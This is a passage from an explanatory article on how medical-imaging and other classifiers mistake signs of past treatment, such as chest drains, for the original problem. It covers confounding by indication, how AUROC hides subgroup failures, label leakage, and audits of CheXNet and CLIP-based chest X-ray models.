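# When signs of past fixes are read as evidence of the original problem

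## What does it mean for a model to mistake a fix for the problem?

Machine-learning models that look for problems, such as disease in an X-ray or a security flaw in a program, learn from past cases. In many of those cases, someone had already acted on the problem and left traces. A model can learn to recognize the traces instead of the problem, and it will then report problems that people have already dealt with. Most of the research on this error comes from medical imaging, but it can occur wherever training data mix untouched cases with repaired ones, as with patched software and sealed roads.

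The standard example is the chest drain. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, the drain, that lets the air out so the lung can expand again. Suppose that a day later the lung has re-expanded, the tube is still in place, and a new X-ray goes through software that flags pneumothorax. The software gives the X-ray a high score because of the tube. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) includes three X-rays from a public US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection that each show a small drain in an upper corner and no pneumothorax.

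In this case the collapsed lung is the hazard, the condition the model should detect or predict. Inserting the drain is the fix, an action people take against the hazard. The tube on the film is a sign of the fix, which means anything in a model's input that a fix left behind. Other examples are a drug order in a patient's record, an added check in a program, and a line of sealant on a road. The software is a classifier, a program that scores how well an input fits a category and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. To build one, developers give each past film a training label, here "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". Training then adjusts the classifier until its scores fit the labels. Nothing in this procedure identifies which part of the film a label refers to.

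### Three questions under one label

The NIH collection contains 112,120 chest X-rays, labelled by software that searched radiologists' written reports for keywords. The radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, looked at the images themselves. About 80 percent of those labelled "pneumothorax" showed a chest tube, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed, probably because the treatment had worked. A doctor could defend the label, since a patient with the tube still in technically has a pneumothorax, but it is a poor description of the image. Oakden-Rayner asked what a model could learn from such labels "other than the appearance of chest tubes".

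The patient with the re-expanded lung did have a collapsed lung earlier, and the drain is fair evidence of that, though doctors also use chest drains to remove fluid or after surgery.

A chest drain doesn't show whether the patient still has a pneumothorax, and sometimes the X-ray doesn't either. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, point out that a small leftover pneumothorax in a patient with a drain may be invisible on an X-ray taken while the patient is lying down. Some of the alarms that a study counts as false may therefore be correct by accident.

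Records of what happened to similar patients do not directly show whether there will be a problem if nobody does anything more, or if someone takes the drain out this afternoon, because those patients went on receiving care. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) separates the risk "under current care", which an ordinary prediction model estimates, from the risk a patient would run if doctors started or withheld a particular treatment. It calls an estimate of the second risk a prediction under intervention. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between a patient's current state and a later event. It adds that even a model that uses only what was on record at the moment of prediction can owe its accuracy to doctors who had already noticed the illness.

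Whether the drained patient's high score is an error depends on what the hospital wanted to know. The tube is good evidence for counting how many patients had a pneumothorax this year, but very poor evidence for moving urgent films to the top of a radiologist's queue, because patients with a tube have already been treated.

Language models face the same ambiguity in text. *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reasons about whether a patient will have a given disease at the next visit. The prompt includes a "medication caveat" against inferring disease "from treatment context alone", for instance from insulin given in hospital, without firmer evidence such as a diagnosis code or laboratory results over time. The system's developers evidently expected this mistake, but the caveat's presence in the prompt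 is not evidence that the model avoids it.

### Four ways to go wrong

A model that treats the sign of a past fix as evidence of the original problem raises false alarms on fixed cases. The usual cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the hazard itself. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists chest drains along with pen marks beside skin lesions and patient position in COVID-19 scans. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, call the drain a "treatment artifact", which sets it apart from the other examples. Position can be a sign of danger, since patients X-rayed lying down are more often critically ill, but a drain is a sign that somebody has already treated the hazard, which is mostly reassuring.

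However, a false alarm on a patient whose pneumothorax has been drained doesn't prove that a model has learned to treat the tube as a sign of pneumothorax. A pneumothorax appears on film as a thin line at the edge of the lung, and other thin lines can look like it. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists thoracic tubes among the common sources of false alarms, along with skin folds and rib edges. A model that confuses lines will also be wrong about skin folds, which are unrelated to treatment, whereas one that has learned "tube means pneumothorax" should respond to the tube in particular.

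The same shortcut can also cause a miss on an unfixed case. If a model has come to expect a drain with every collapsed lung, it gives a collapsed lung without one too low a score. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found many such cases when a radiologist reviewed one model's misses. They stress that an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. Misses and false alarms often occur in the same model. For example, Rueckel and colleagues tested an algorithm that could not rank undrained collapsed lungs above drained lungs that were not collapsed. The two mistakes still need separate counts because a false alarm takes up a radiologist's time and may lead to an unnecessary procedure, whereas a miss leaves an emergency waiting in the queue. Raising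 the alarm threshold also reduces false alarms at the expense of more misses, so a developer can make the false alarms go away without fixing the shortcut.

A model can also fail to respond to a fix. For example, a detector of software flaws might give a function the same high score before and after a programmer patches it by adding a check. As in the drain case, the model flags something that has already been repaired, but here the fix hasn't raised the score. The model has failed to detect the check or to recognize what it does. Deleting every sign of the fix from the input would therefore not help, though it would in the drain case.

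Telling the two apart takes care because a successful fix changes a case in two ways. It removes the hazard, which ought to lower the score, and adds a sign, which may raise it. If a patient's film scores 0.8 both before and after treatment, the model may have responded to neither change, or it may have responded to both and the effects cancelled out. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish these possibilities, but comparing the fixed case with the same fixed case without the sign can.

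In the reverse error, a fix makes a dangerous case look safe. The fix may work, as when a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated such patients intensively. It may also fail, as when a patch adds a plausible check in the wrong place or sealant covers a crack that is still growing. In both situations the history of repair lowers the risk score, whereas the drain raises it. This is the main reason to distinguish the reverse error from the false alarm. A developer who corrects false alarms by teaching a model that fixed cases are safe makes the reverse error more likely.

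### Reading the measurements

This research often uses three measures, all of which can hide the problem. Suppose a model that relies heavily on the chest drain is given five invented X-rays.

| Film | Lung collapsed? | Drain visible? | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | no | 0.3 |
| C | no | yes | 0.8 |
| D | no | no | 0.2 |
| E | no | no | 0.1 |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For example, if films A and B show collapsed lungs and three other films show sound ones, there are six pairs of a collapsed lung and a sound one. If film A scores above all three sound films and film B scores above two, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83, which is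 as good as or better than many published systems.

Only B and C, the untreated emergency and the patient who is already better, are in the wrong order. Kina and Petersen call a film aligned if the hazard and the sign of the fix are both present or both absent (A, D and E), and misaligned if only one of them is present (B and C). The AUROC is 1 on the aligned films alone and 0 on the misaligned films, which is far worse than chance. The overall figure depends on how many films of each kind are in the test, and aligned films tend to outnumber misaligned ones because most hospitals treat most of the collapsed lungs they find.

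The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that set off an alarm. With the threshold at 0.5, the model flags A and C, so one of the three sound lungs gets a false alarm. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here one of two. It depends heavily on how common the hazard is, which we can't estimate from five films. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* reports figures for a commercial chest X-ray product on patients of whom 2.0 percent had a pneumothorax. At its most sensitive setting, the product caught 70 percent of them, with a false positive rate of 5 percent. In a thousand such films, 20 would show a pneumothorax, and the product would flag 14 of those and 49 of the other 980. So 14 of its 63 alarms, or 22 percent, would be correct, in line with the published 0.23.

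A false positive rate that seems tolerable on average, such as 5 percent, can be much higher for some patients. Suppose (these numbers are made up) that 40 of the 980 patients without a pneumothorax have a drain, and that 30 of the 49 false alarms are for these patients. The rate is then 75 percent for patients with a drain and 2 percent for everyone else. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss that the product is useless on the ward where patients recover from a pneumothorax.

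### Confounding by indication

Epidemiologists knew of a similar error long before anyone trained a classifier on X-rays. People who take a medicine for an illness are often sicker than people who do not, because the illness is why they take it, so a careless comparison makes the medicine look harmful. This is an example of confounding. A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them occur together although neither causes the other. In an example from *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, people who carry a cigarette lighter have more strokes, and the confounder is smoking.

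When the common cause is the reason for a treatment, the problem is called confounding by indication. *Assessment and Control for Confounding by Indication in Observational Studies* (Psaty, Koepsell and colleagues, 1999) describes it as arising when a drug is a marker for a condition that both triggers the treatment and raises the risk of the outcome. Among the patients studied, who were taking drugs for high blood pressure, those on beta-blockers alone had 1.26 times the heart attack risk of those on diuretics alone. But doctors also prescribe beta-blockers for angina, chest pain caused by heart disease, which is itself a warning of heart attacks. Among patients without existing cardiovascular disease, the ratio was 1.00. The excess risk was confined to patients with heart disease, as one would expect if the drug was mostly a marker for that disease.

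A collapsed lung leads a doctor to insert a chest tube, and it also leads somebody to write "pneumothorax" in the report from which the label comes. The collapse is the common cause, and the tube stands in for it, which explains why the tube is a good predictor while the collapse lasts but a bad one afterwards. Radiology papers, including Rueckel and colleagues', tend to call the tube itself a confounder, but on the common-cause definition the confounder is the collapse.

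The drain error and confounding by indication share this causal structure, but they lead to different mistakes. van Geloven and colleagues discuss a model of cardiovascular risk built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it gives a five-year risk of 11 percent. If the entry is changed to "no medication", the risk drops to 8 percent. Both numbers could be accurate forecasts for women with those records, since the women on medication probably had a history of high blood pressure that the model did not include. A user who sees the difference as a reason to stop the pills mistakes a forecast under current care for a prediction under intervention. In the drain error, the model is already wrong about the present, before anyone considers a treatment.

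Catalog of Bias' *Confounding by indication* notes that this bias may lower an apparent risk as well as raise it, so the older literature offers no rule that treated cases will always look too dangerous.

The remedies for confounding by indication don't carry over easily either. Psaty and colleagues recommend matching patients, splitting them into groups or adjusting statistically. All three methods compare people who have the same indication, so they work only if someone has measured it. For a chest drain, the indication is usually a pneumothorax, and the hospital bought the classifier to find out whether the patient still has one.

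## Why does ordinary training produce this error?

In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. For the drained lung, one arrow runs from the hazard, the collapse, to the fix, and another runs from the fix to its sign. Arrows also run from the collapse to the label and to its own visible evidence, the thin line at the edge of the lung. No arrow joins the sign to the label, so they are linked only through the collapse.

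The drain also affects later X-rays, because it lets the collapsed lung expand again. Today's X-ray shows a tube because the lung was collapsed yesterday, but the tube has since corrected the collapse.

A classifier has to work backward from the picture to its cause. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) calls this anticausal prediction and gives brain scans as an example, where the disease changes the brain and the brain determines the pixels. The thin line and the tube are both effects of a collapsed lung, so only someone who knows what a drain is for would treat them differently.

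Training rewards a model for agreeing with the labels. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) write in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that the algorithm "uses all available patterns to do that", whether they come from the disease or from the hospital's routines. They think it unhelpful to call this cheating, because radiologists also want to know who ordered a film and why. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) attributes the error to the change of setting, since the shortcut carries information about the label that the rest of the input lacks during training, but carries none once the model is in use.

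### A worked example

In an invented set of 1,200 training films, half show a collapsed lung. A drain is visible in 75 percent of the films with a collapse and 25 percent of those without, the proportions Kina and Petersen used when they built training sets to study this shortcut. Of the 600 films with a drain, 450 therefore show a collapse. Before the model uses any other feature, a film with a drain has a 75 percent chance of showing a collapse, and a film without one has a 25 percent chance.

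The lung itself also provides evidence. Suppose a thin line is visible in two thirds of collapsed lungs and, because of skin folds and the like, in one third of lungs that aren't collapsed, with or without a drain. Seeing the line then doubles the odds of a collapse, and not seeing it halves them. An untreated patient with a collapsed lung and a visible line starts at odds of 1 to 3, which double to 2 to 3, a probability of 40 percent. A treated patient who has recovered and shows no line starts at 3 to 1, which halves to 3 to 2, or 60 percent, so the recovered patient ranks above the one who still needs treatment.

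| Drain visible? | Line visible? | Collapsed lungs | Sound lungs | Share collapsed, and model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| yes | no | 150 | 100 | 60% |
| no | yes | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| no | no | 50 | 300 | 14% |

The scores in the table are calibrated, which means that, for example, 40 percent of the cases scored at 40 percent would have the hazard, and likewise for every other score. The usual training objective penalizes a score more the further it is from the truth, and the average penalty is lowest when the scores equal the shares in the table. Scoring the emergency above the recovered patient would therefore raise the average penalty.

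Kina and Petersen base their account of shortcuts on the fact that ordinary training tends to calibrate scores to how common the disease was in each group, here films with and without a drain. They also use a theorem from algorithmic fairness research. When a disease is more common in one group, the average calibrated score for sick patients, the average for healthy patients, or both must differ between the groups, except in degenerate cases. In the example, both differ. Collapsed lungs average 77 percent with a drain and 31 percent without, and sound lungs average 69 percent with a drain and 23 percent without.

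Counting right answers makes it even clearer why training pushes the model to rely on the drain. With the alarm threshold at 50 percent, the model flags every film with a drain and no others, regardless of the line, and is right on 900 of the 1,200 films. A model that ignored drains and went by the line would be right on only 800.

A drain triples the odds of collapse, and its absence divides them by three. An untreated, collapsed lung will therefore be given a higher probability of collapse than a treated, recovered one only if the appearance of the lung favours collapse more than nine times as strongly in the first film as in the second. In real data this factor can be larger. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) used 4,758 films from a public pneumothorax collection, half of them positive. About 74 percent of the positive films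 showed a drain, against 11 percent of the negatives. From those counts, the probability of pneumothorax before considering the lung itself is 87 percent for a film with a drain and 23 percent for one without, which makes the factor about 22.

### The sign is easier to see than the hazard

The model in the example at least gives the line its due weight, but a trained network may not. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with a core feature that matched the label 90 percent of the time and a less reliable shortcut, then made the shortcut more prominent in the input. They measured bias by comparing each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, so that reasonable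 use of the shortcut didn't count as bias.

Networks favoured a shortcut over a more reliable feature when the shortcut was prominent enough. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single standard hidden layer was enough to produce it, and extra layers made it worse. In an image version of the task, the colours of a circle and a square gave clues to the label. A standard image network relied on the colour of the larger shape even when it predicted the label less reliably.

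A chest tube is bright and can cross much of the film, while the edge of a collapsed lung may be a hairline, so the tube is probably the more available feature as well as the more predictive one.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) also gives a mathematical account of how this happens during training. It studies a small network whose label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input alone helps predict the label. A third input has no part in the rule but usually agrees with the label. Training adjusts the network's weights, batch by batch, to reduce its errors. The weight on the third input grows exponentially, and soon the network can use that input alone to classify most cases correctly by a wide margin. Those cases then produce very little error, so training does little to move the network toward the real rule.

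In one simplified setting, as the number of inputs grows, accuracy provably tends to 100 percent on cases where the shortcut agrees with the label and to zero where it disagrees. This happens with roughly the amount of data that would be enough to learn the rule without the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also shows mathematically, in another simplified setting, that the shortcut is learned faster early in training.

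But the theorem applies only when the disagreeing cases become vanishingly rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for what happens when they remain a constant share, and the result is milder. The network seems to learn the real rule eventually, though it also keeps the shortcut. This milder result is more relevant to the worked example, where a quarter of the films are disagreeing cases (a collapse without a drain, or a drain without a collapse).

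Li and colleagues tested cases where the hazard is faint. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of eight large pretrained image models, leaving the models themselves unchanged. Two of these classifiers caught 97 and 96 percent of small pneumothoraces when a tube was in the picture, but none of the eight did better than guessing when there was no tube. Further training of the whole network helped, but one of the more improved models still caught only 72 percent.

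This result has two possible explanations. The classifiers may never have learned the faint line, or they may have learned it but given films without a tube such a low starting score that few reached the threshold, as in the table. Li and colleagues also had the models outline the pneumothorax, and the outlines of small ones were poor with or without a tube. That favours the first explanation, although outlining is harder than detection. But Kina and Petersen improved the ranking of misaligned films by recalibrating a finished model's scores, which would not have worked if the model had learned nothing about the lung. Both faults probably occur, in proportions that vary between models.

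### Why a held-out test doesn't reveal the error

Developers normally test a model on films held out from their own data. Those films come from the same hospitals, where doctors treated the same conditions in the same way, so the drain predicts the label there too. In the worked example, the model that uses the drain would score an AUROC of 0.81 on the held-out films and the model that uses only the line would score 0.67, so a developer relying on this test would choose the model that uses the drain.

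AUROC hides the error because it averages over all comparisons between a positive and a negative film. In the example, 56 percent of these comparisons pair a drained collapse with an undrained sound lung, and the model ranks them all correctly. Only 6 percent pair an undrained collapse with a drained sound lung, and the model ranks them all incorrectly. In the other 38 percent, both films have a drain or neither does, so the drain cannot affect the order. The comparisons that expose the error are even rarer in Li and colleagues' films, at about 3 percent.

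Kina and Petersen exposed the failure by building a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of film. A standard network trained in the ordinary way scored 0.995 on the aligned films and 0.226 on the misaligned ones. The test had only 100 films, but they repeated the training ten times and the results barely changed.

The same averaging hides a weakness on untreated patients. Suppose 80 percent of the positives have a drain, and the model's AUROC is 0.95 for them and 0.75 for the other 20 percent, measured against the same negatives. The overall AUROC is the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91. That suggests a good detector, but most of the positives are patients whose doctors had already found the problem.

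Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported similar numbers for a well-known chest X-ray model: 0.94 for positives with drains, 0.77 for positives without, and 0.87 overall, with drains in 80 percent of the positives. The overall figure is lower than the 0.91 the formula gives, so the three figures probably weren't all calculated with the same set of negatives, but the gap between treated and untreated patients is large either way.

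Splitting the test by drain can also miss the error. If we compare drained films only with drained films, and undrained only with undrained, the model in the worked example scores 0.67 in both groups, even though it is a drain detector. Pedersen and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without. Their counts list separate negatives for each group, which suggests that they also compared films only within each group. If so, the small gap offers little reassurance that their model avoided the shortcut. Their drain labels for the negative films were also unreliable.

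### Using the model before anyone has acted

A detector is most useful on patients nobody has treated yet, and their films have no drain. Suppose a hospital runs the model from the worked example on 1,200 new arrivals, half of whom have a collapsed lung. That share is far too high for a real hospital, but it keeps the numbers comparable. The model gives a score of 40 percent to the 400 collapsed lungs with a visible line and 14 percent to the other 200. At a threshold of 50 percent it flags none of them, while a model that used only the line would have caught 400.

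The scores are also no longer calibrated. Among these new arrivals, two thirds of the films with a visible line show a collapse, but the model scores them at 40 percent. The same model would flag every patient on a recovery ward where all of them have drains.

The scores still rank the new arrivals as well as the line allows, so a much lower threshold would recover the 400. But the hospital had no reason to lower it based on the held-out test. And no threshold will help if the network never learned the line properly.

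Lasko and colleagues call this kind of breakdown a failure to transport, and they count the same hospital at a later date as a new site. If doctors there began to leave small pneumothoraces undrained, a larger share of the films without a drain would show a collapsed lung. The model's starting points would then be out of date, even if the software and the X-ray machines had not changed.

### Labels that describe the episode

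So far the labels have been correct, because a film counted as positive only if the lung was collapsed when the film was taken. Labels from medical records often describe the whole illness instead. In the worked example, suppose the 150 treated, recovered patients keep the label "pneumothorax" because that is why they are in hospital. Every film with a drain is now positive, so the best score for a model to give such a film is 100 percent, whatever the lung looks like. If the test labels have the same flaw, false alarms on recovered patients count as correct answers, and the measured AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.93. Measured against the actual state of the lungs, it falls to 0.78.

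Labels taken from radiology reports can introduce this error because radiologists write reports with the patient's history in mind. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labelled 650 films without the reports and, separately, the reports without the films. Agreement between the two sets of labels depended strongly on the disease, and for some diseases the model that scored best on one set scored badly on the other. Whether labels describe the patient or the image can therefore change which model scores best, though the comparison doesn't establish which set is right.

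Labelling software adds a coarser mismatch because it mostly assigns labels to a whole study or report, not to each image, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some reports contain no finding at all. *PadChest* (2019), which describes a large Spanish collection, notes that reports on hospital patients often record only that something is unchanged. It instructs users to copy the label from an earlier study of the same patient or, if there is none, to remove the "unchanged" label, because a model could not learn it from the image.

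Diagnosis codes cover an even longer period. Hospitals assign them mainly for billing and finalize them only after discharge, as Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. Ramadan and colleagues gave models only the codes from a hospital stay and had them predict whether the patient died during it. The models reached an AUROC of about 0.97, helped by codes such as "brain death". Of 92 published models that predicted something within a single stay, 37 used such codes as inputs. Because a code can reflect events from later in the stay, it is also a poor label for an X-ray taken halfway through.

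Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, traced the labels in a benchmark of 29,083 chest X-rays back to their source. Whoever built it had taken each patient's labels from a single admission and copied them to all of that patient's films, some taken years apart. As a result, 36 percent of the films had labels from their own admission, 32 percent from an earlier one and 32 percent from a later one. A third of the films labelled as pneumonia came from admissions without a matching pneumonia code.

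That was a mistake in one dataset, and Bui and colleagues could correct it by matching films to admissions. But matching doesn't solve the problem within an admission. If a patient's pneumonia clears up on Thursday, the admission's code still applies to Friday's film.

Software projects also record past fixes in the commit history, the log of changes to a program. An entry such as "fix buffer overflow" is good evidence that a function once had a flaw and that a programmer patched it. If someone building a training set labels the function vulnerable without noting which version had the flaw, the patched code gets the label that belongs to the unpatched code. Training on that label would push a model to treat the check the patch added as a sign of a vulnerability.

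## Do chest X-ray models detect the disease or its treatment?

The chest drain became the standard example of this error through an audit that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published in 2019 and expanded in 2020. They examined a public copy of CheXNet, a neural network trained on the NIH collection. Its developers had said it detected pneumonia at the level of a radiologist. Oakden-Rayner looked through the films the network had misread, without a fixed list of faults to check, and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. She then labelled the pneumothorax films in the test set by whether they showed a drain, so the group could measure the network's performance on treated and untreated patients separately.

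This produced the AUROCs quoted earlier, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Even at a threshold low enough to flag half of the films without a pneumothorax, the network missed 15 percent of the untreated cases, compared with 1 percent of those with a drain.

The audit also gives a positive predictive value of 0.90 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.60 for those without. This is the hardest of the three gaps to interpret, because positive predictive value depends on how common the cases are. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80 percent of the pneumothoraces had a drain. Suppose the network raised 900 correct alarms on drained pneumothoraces and 100 false alarms, which gives 0.90. If it were equally good at finding undrained ones, it would raise only 225 correct alarms on them, because there are a quarter as many. With the same 100 false alarms, the value would be 0.69. Much of the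 drop to 0.60 could therefore come from the smaller number of undrained cases.

The audit's overall AUROC of 0.87 is lower than the 0.91 that its other figures imply. With 80 percent of the positives drained, the overall share of cases caught should also be higher, at 96 percent rather than the reported 94. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't say how they chose the negatives, so the mismatch may come from using different sets of negatives. A smaller share of drained films would also explain it. Pedersen and colleagues count 1,692 drained films among the 2,665 pneumothorax films in the NIH test set, or 63 percent. With that share, the expected figures are 0.88 and 94 percent, almost exactly what the audit reports. This explanation seems likelier, and it doesn't change the gap between treated and untreated patients.

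### Why the gap is not proof

A network could do better on drained patients without using the drain at all. If a hospital drains only large pneumothoraces and leaves small ones to heal by themselves, a network that responds only to the width of the air gap will give drained patients higher scores. Small untreated pneumothoraces are faint enough that radiologists often miss them, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that this may have exaggerated their result. They also expected the labels on drained films to be more accurate, and the network had more of those films to learn from. Either advantage would improve its results on drained patients even if it had learned nothing about drains.

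The replication in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* did not settle whether chest X-ray models detect the disease or its treatment. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging learned to recognise chest drains from published guides, then labelled films from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,314 chest X-rays. A network developed with 24,000 CheXpert films reached an AUROC of 0.85 on drained pneumothoraces and 0.77 on undrained ones. On NIH films, which came from a different hospital, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. Increasing the number of development films from 4,000 to 24,000 narrowed the CheXpert gap only from 0.10 to 0.08.

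The result therefore holds for a second collection and for labels by non-experts. But all these tests used 300 negative films, none of which showed a drain, so these numbers could have come from a network that had learned to spot drains or from one that measured the air gap.

Films that show a drain but no pneumothorax would distinguish a network that responds only to the air gap from one that has learned "tube means pneumothorax." The first should score such a film like any other film without a pneumothorax, while the second should score it high.

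### Films with a drain and no pneumothorax

In 2020, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*. They collected more than 6,400 X-rays of patients lying down and recorded the size of each pneumothorax and whether a tube was in place. They tested CheXNet and a second network, both trained on public collections with labels extracted automatically from reports. When they compared X-rays showing a pneumothorax but no tube with X-rays showing a tube but no pneumothorax, the networks' ability to tell the two groups apart was, in their words, "completely eliminated".

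*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) gives the CheXNet figures in more detail. In its version of the collection, 73 percent of the 1,476 films with a pneumothorax show a tube, compared with 627 (13 percent) of the 4,782 films without one. The ranges below cover three sizes of pneumothorax.

| Films with a pneumothorax | Films without one | CheXNet's AUROC |
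|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | No drain | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| All | All | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| No drain | Drain visible | 0.48 to 0.59 |

The last row is the strongest evidence that CheXNet relies on the drain, because it addresses the objection about size. If CheXNet did badly on undrained pneumothoraces only because they were small, it should have detected the large ones better. Its AUROC for undrained air gaps wider than 2 centimetres was 0.55, with a confidence interval that included chance. Doctors at this hospital had not reserved drains for the large cases either, since the share with a tube was between 72 and 76 percent in all three size groups. Oddly, the smallest pneumothoraces gave the best result, 0.59, and the only confidence interval entirely above 0.5.

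A score near 0.5 suggests that CheXNet responded to both the collapsed lung and the drain, and that each raised its output by about the same amount. A network that detected only drains would have scored close to 0 in this comparison, because it would have ranked every drained film above every undrained one. The network that Kina and Petersen deliberately trained on skewed data did worse on its misaligned films, scoring 0.226. CheXNet learned from ordinary hospital data, and its shortcut offset the effect of the disease without outweighing it.

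The remaining alternative explanation is that something other than the drain raised the scores, since patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax often have other problems, such as fluid around the lung, or have had chest surgery. Comparing a model's scores for a film and an edited copy would settle this. *RadEdit* (2023) describes an image editor that can erase a pneumothorax and keep the drain, but such edits are hard to get right. An older method tried on the same film as RadEdit failed to remove the pneumothorax and left something that looked like a wire.

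Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 emergency department films of upright patients, with no tubes or other foreign material in view. These conditions are close to those in which a detector would be most useful. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.72, compared with 0.89 in the original publication. Three radiology residents, pooling their judgments, reached 0.96 on the same films, and residents from other specialties reached 0.84.

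A network often does worse at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to treatment, such as different X-ray machines, but a general problem of that kind would probably have lowered more of CheXNet's scores on these emergency films. CheXNet beat its published figures on fluid around the lung (0.90 against 0.86) and pneumonia (0.88 against 0.77), and did about the same on small nodules. Apart from pneumothorax, only larger masses showed a clear drop. Pneumothorax is the one finding for which the training films usually contained a tube and the emergency films never did.

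### Models that learn from reports

CheXNet, from 2017, was trained on single-word labels. Newer models learn from the full text of radiologists' reports, which can state that a tube is in place and that the lung has re-expanded. One might hope that these models would learn to tell the disease from its treatment.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six CLIP-based models. These models are trained to turn an X-ray and its report into similar lists of numbers. To check an X-ray for pneumothorax, the user sees whether its numbers are closer to those for the phrase "Chest Pneumothorax" or "Chest No Findings". Sourget and colleagues ran this test on NIH X-rays, once with only drained pneumothoraces as positives and once with only undrained ones.

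Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall is the share of pneumothoraces that the model detects. The curve shows how precision falls as a lower threshold raises recall. They rescaled the area so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when drains were present.

The abstract reports a gap for all six models, but the results section excludes CXR-CLIP. That exception isn't evidence that CXR-CLIP is robust, because a model that can't detect the disease can't show much of a gap, and on a different collection CXR-CLIP had an AUROC of 0.45 for pneumothorax, slightly worse than guessing. The size of the other five gaps is also uncertain, because rescaling fixes only the ends of the scale. Scores in between still depend on how common the disease is, and the drained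 group contained more positives.

Pedersen and colleagues examined one of the five models, MedCLIP, more closely in August 2026. They left its image network unchanged and attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, at successive depths. Each probe was trained to detect pneumothorax from what the network had computed by that point. The last probe gave the AUROCs quoted earlier, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap is much smaller than in the other studies, but the comparison was probably the kind that hides the error.

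They found a further sign of the shortcut in the later layers. Among films without a pneumothorax, the probes were more confident when a drain was present. But confidence here means distance from a score of 0.5 in either direction, so the curves don't show whether the drain moved the probes' scores toward pneumothorax or further from it, and only the first would be the drain error.

### Who labelled the drains?

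Results like these depend on knowing which negative films show a drain, and the NIH collection doesn't record drains. NEATX, a public set of drain labels, covers only the NIH films with a pneumothorax, so Sourget and colleagues trained a second network on NEATX to label the rest. Pedersen and colleagues reused the labels it produced.

Those labels mark a drain in 10,494 of the 22,931 negative test films, or 46 percent. That is hard to believe, because the share was 13 percent in the Munich hospital's films, which all came from patients lying down. The labelling network probably mistook other lines and catheters for drains. It also missed real ones. Of five images that Pedersen and colleagues show from their manual check, three have a visible drain and the label "no drain", though five hand-picked images can't be used to estimate an error rate.

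This makes MedCLIP's small gap hard to interpret. If most of the supposedly drained negatives had no tube, a model that relied on drains should have shown a larger gap, so the result is some evidence that MedCLIP doesn't rely on them. If they contained catheters that MedCLIP also mistakes for drains, the gap would shrink even if MedCLIP relied on drains.

Other groups have had the same difficulty. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector with a sensitivity of 100 percent and an accuracy of 97.1 percent on held-out NEATX films. All of those films show a pneumothorax, so the figures don't establish how well the detector works on films without one, and its developers warn that its labels may be noisy. Kina and Petersen built a detector for CheXpert whose AUROC was 0.84 on 60 test images. They kept only the films with its most confident predictions, which gives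 cleaner labels but removes the films in which a drain is hard to see. The Munich figures are stronger evidence than these because people checked every film for a tube, including the negatives. Two medical students did most of the checking, and a radiology resident reviewed the doubtful cases.

### A model that gave the drain as its reason

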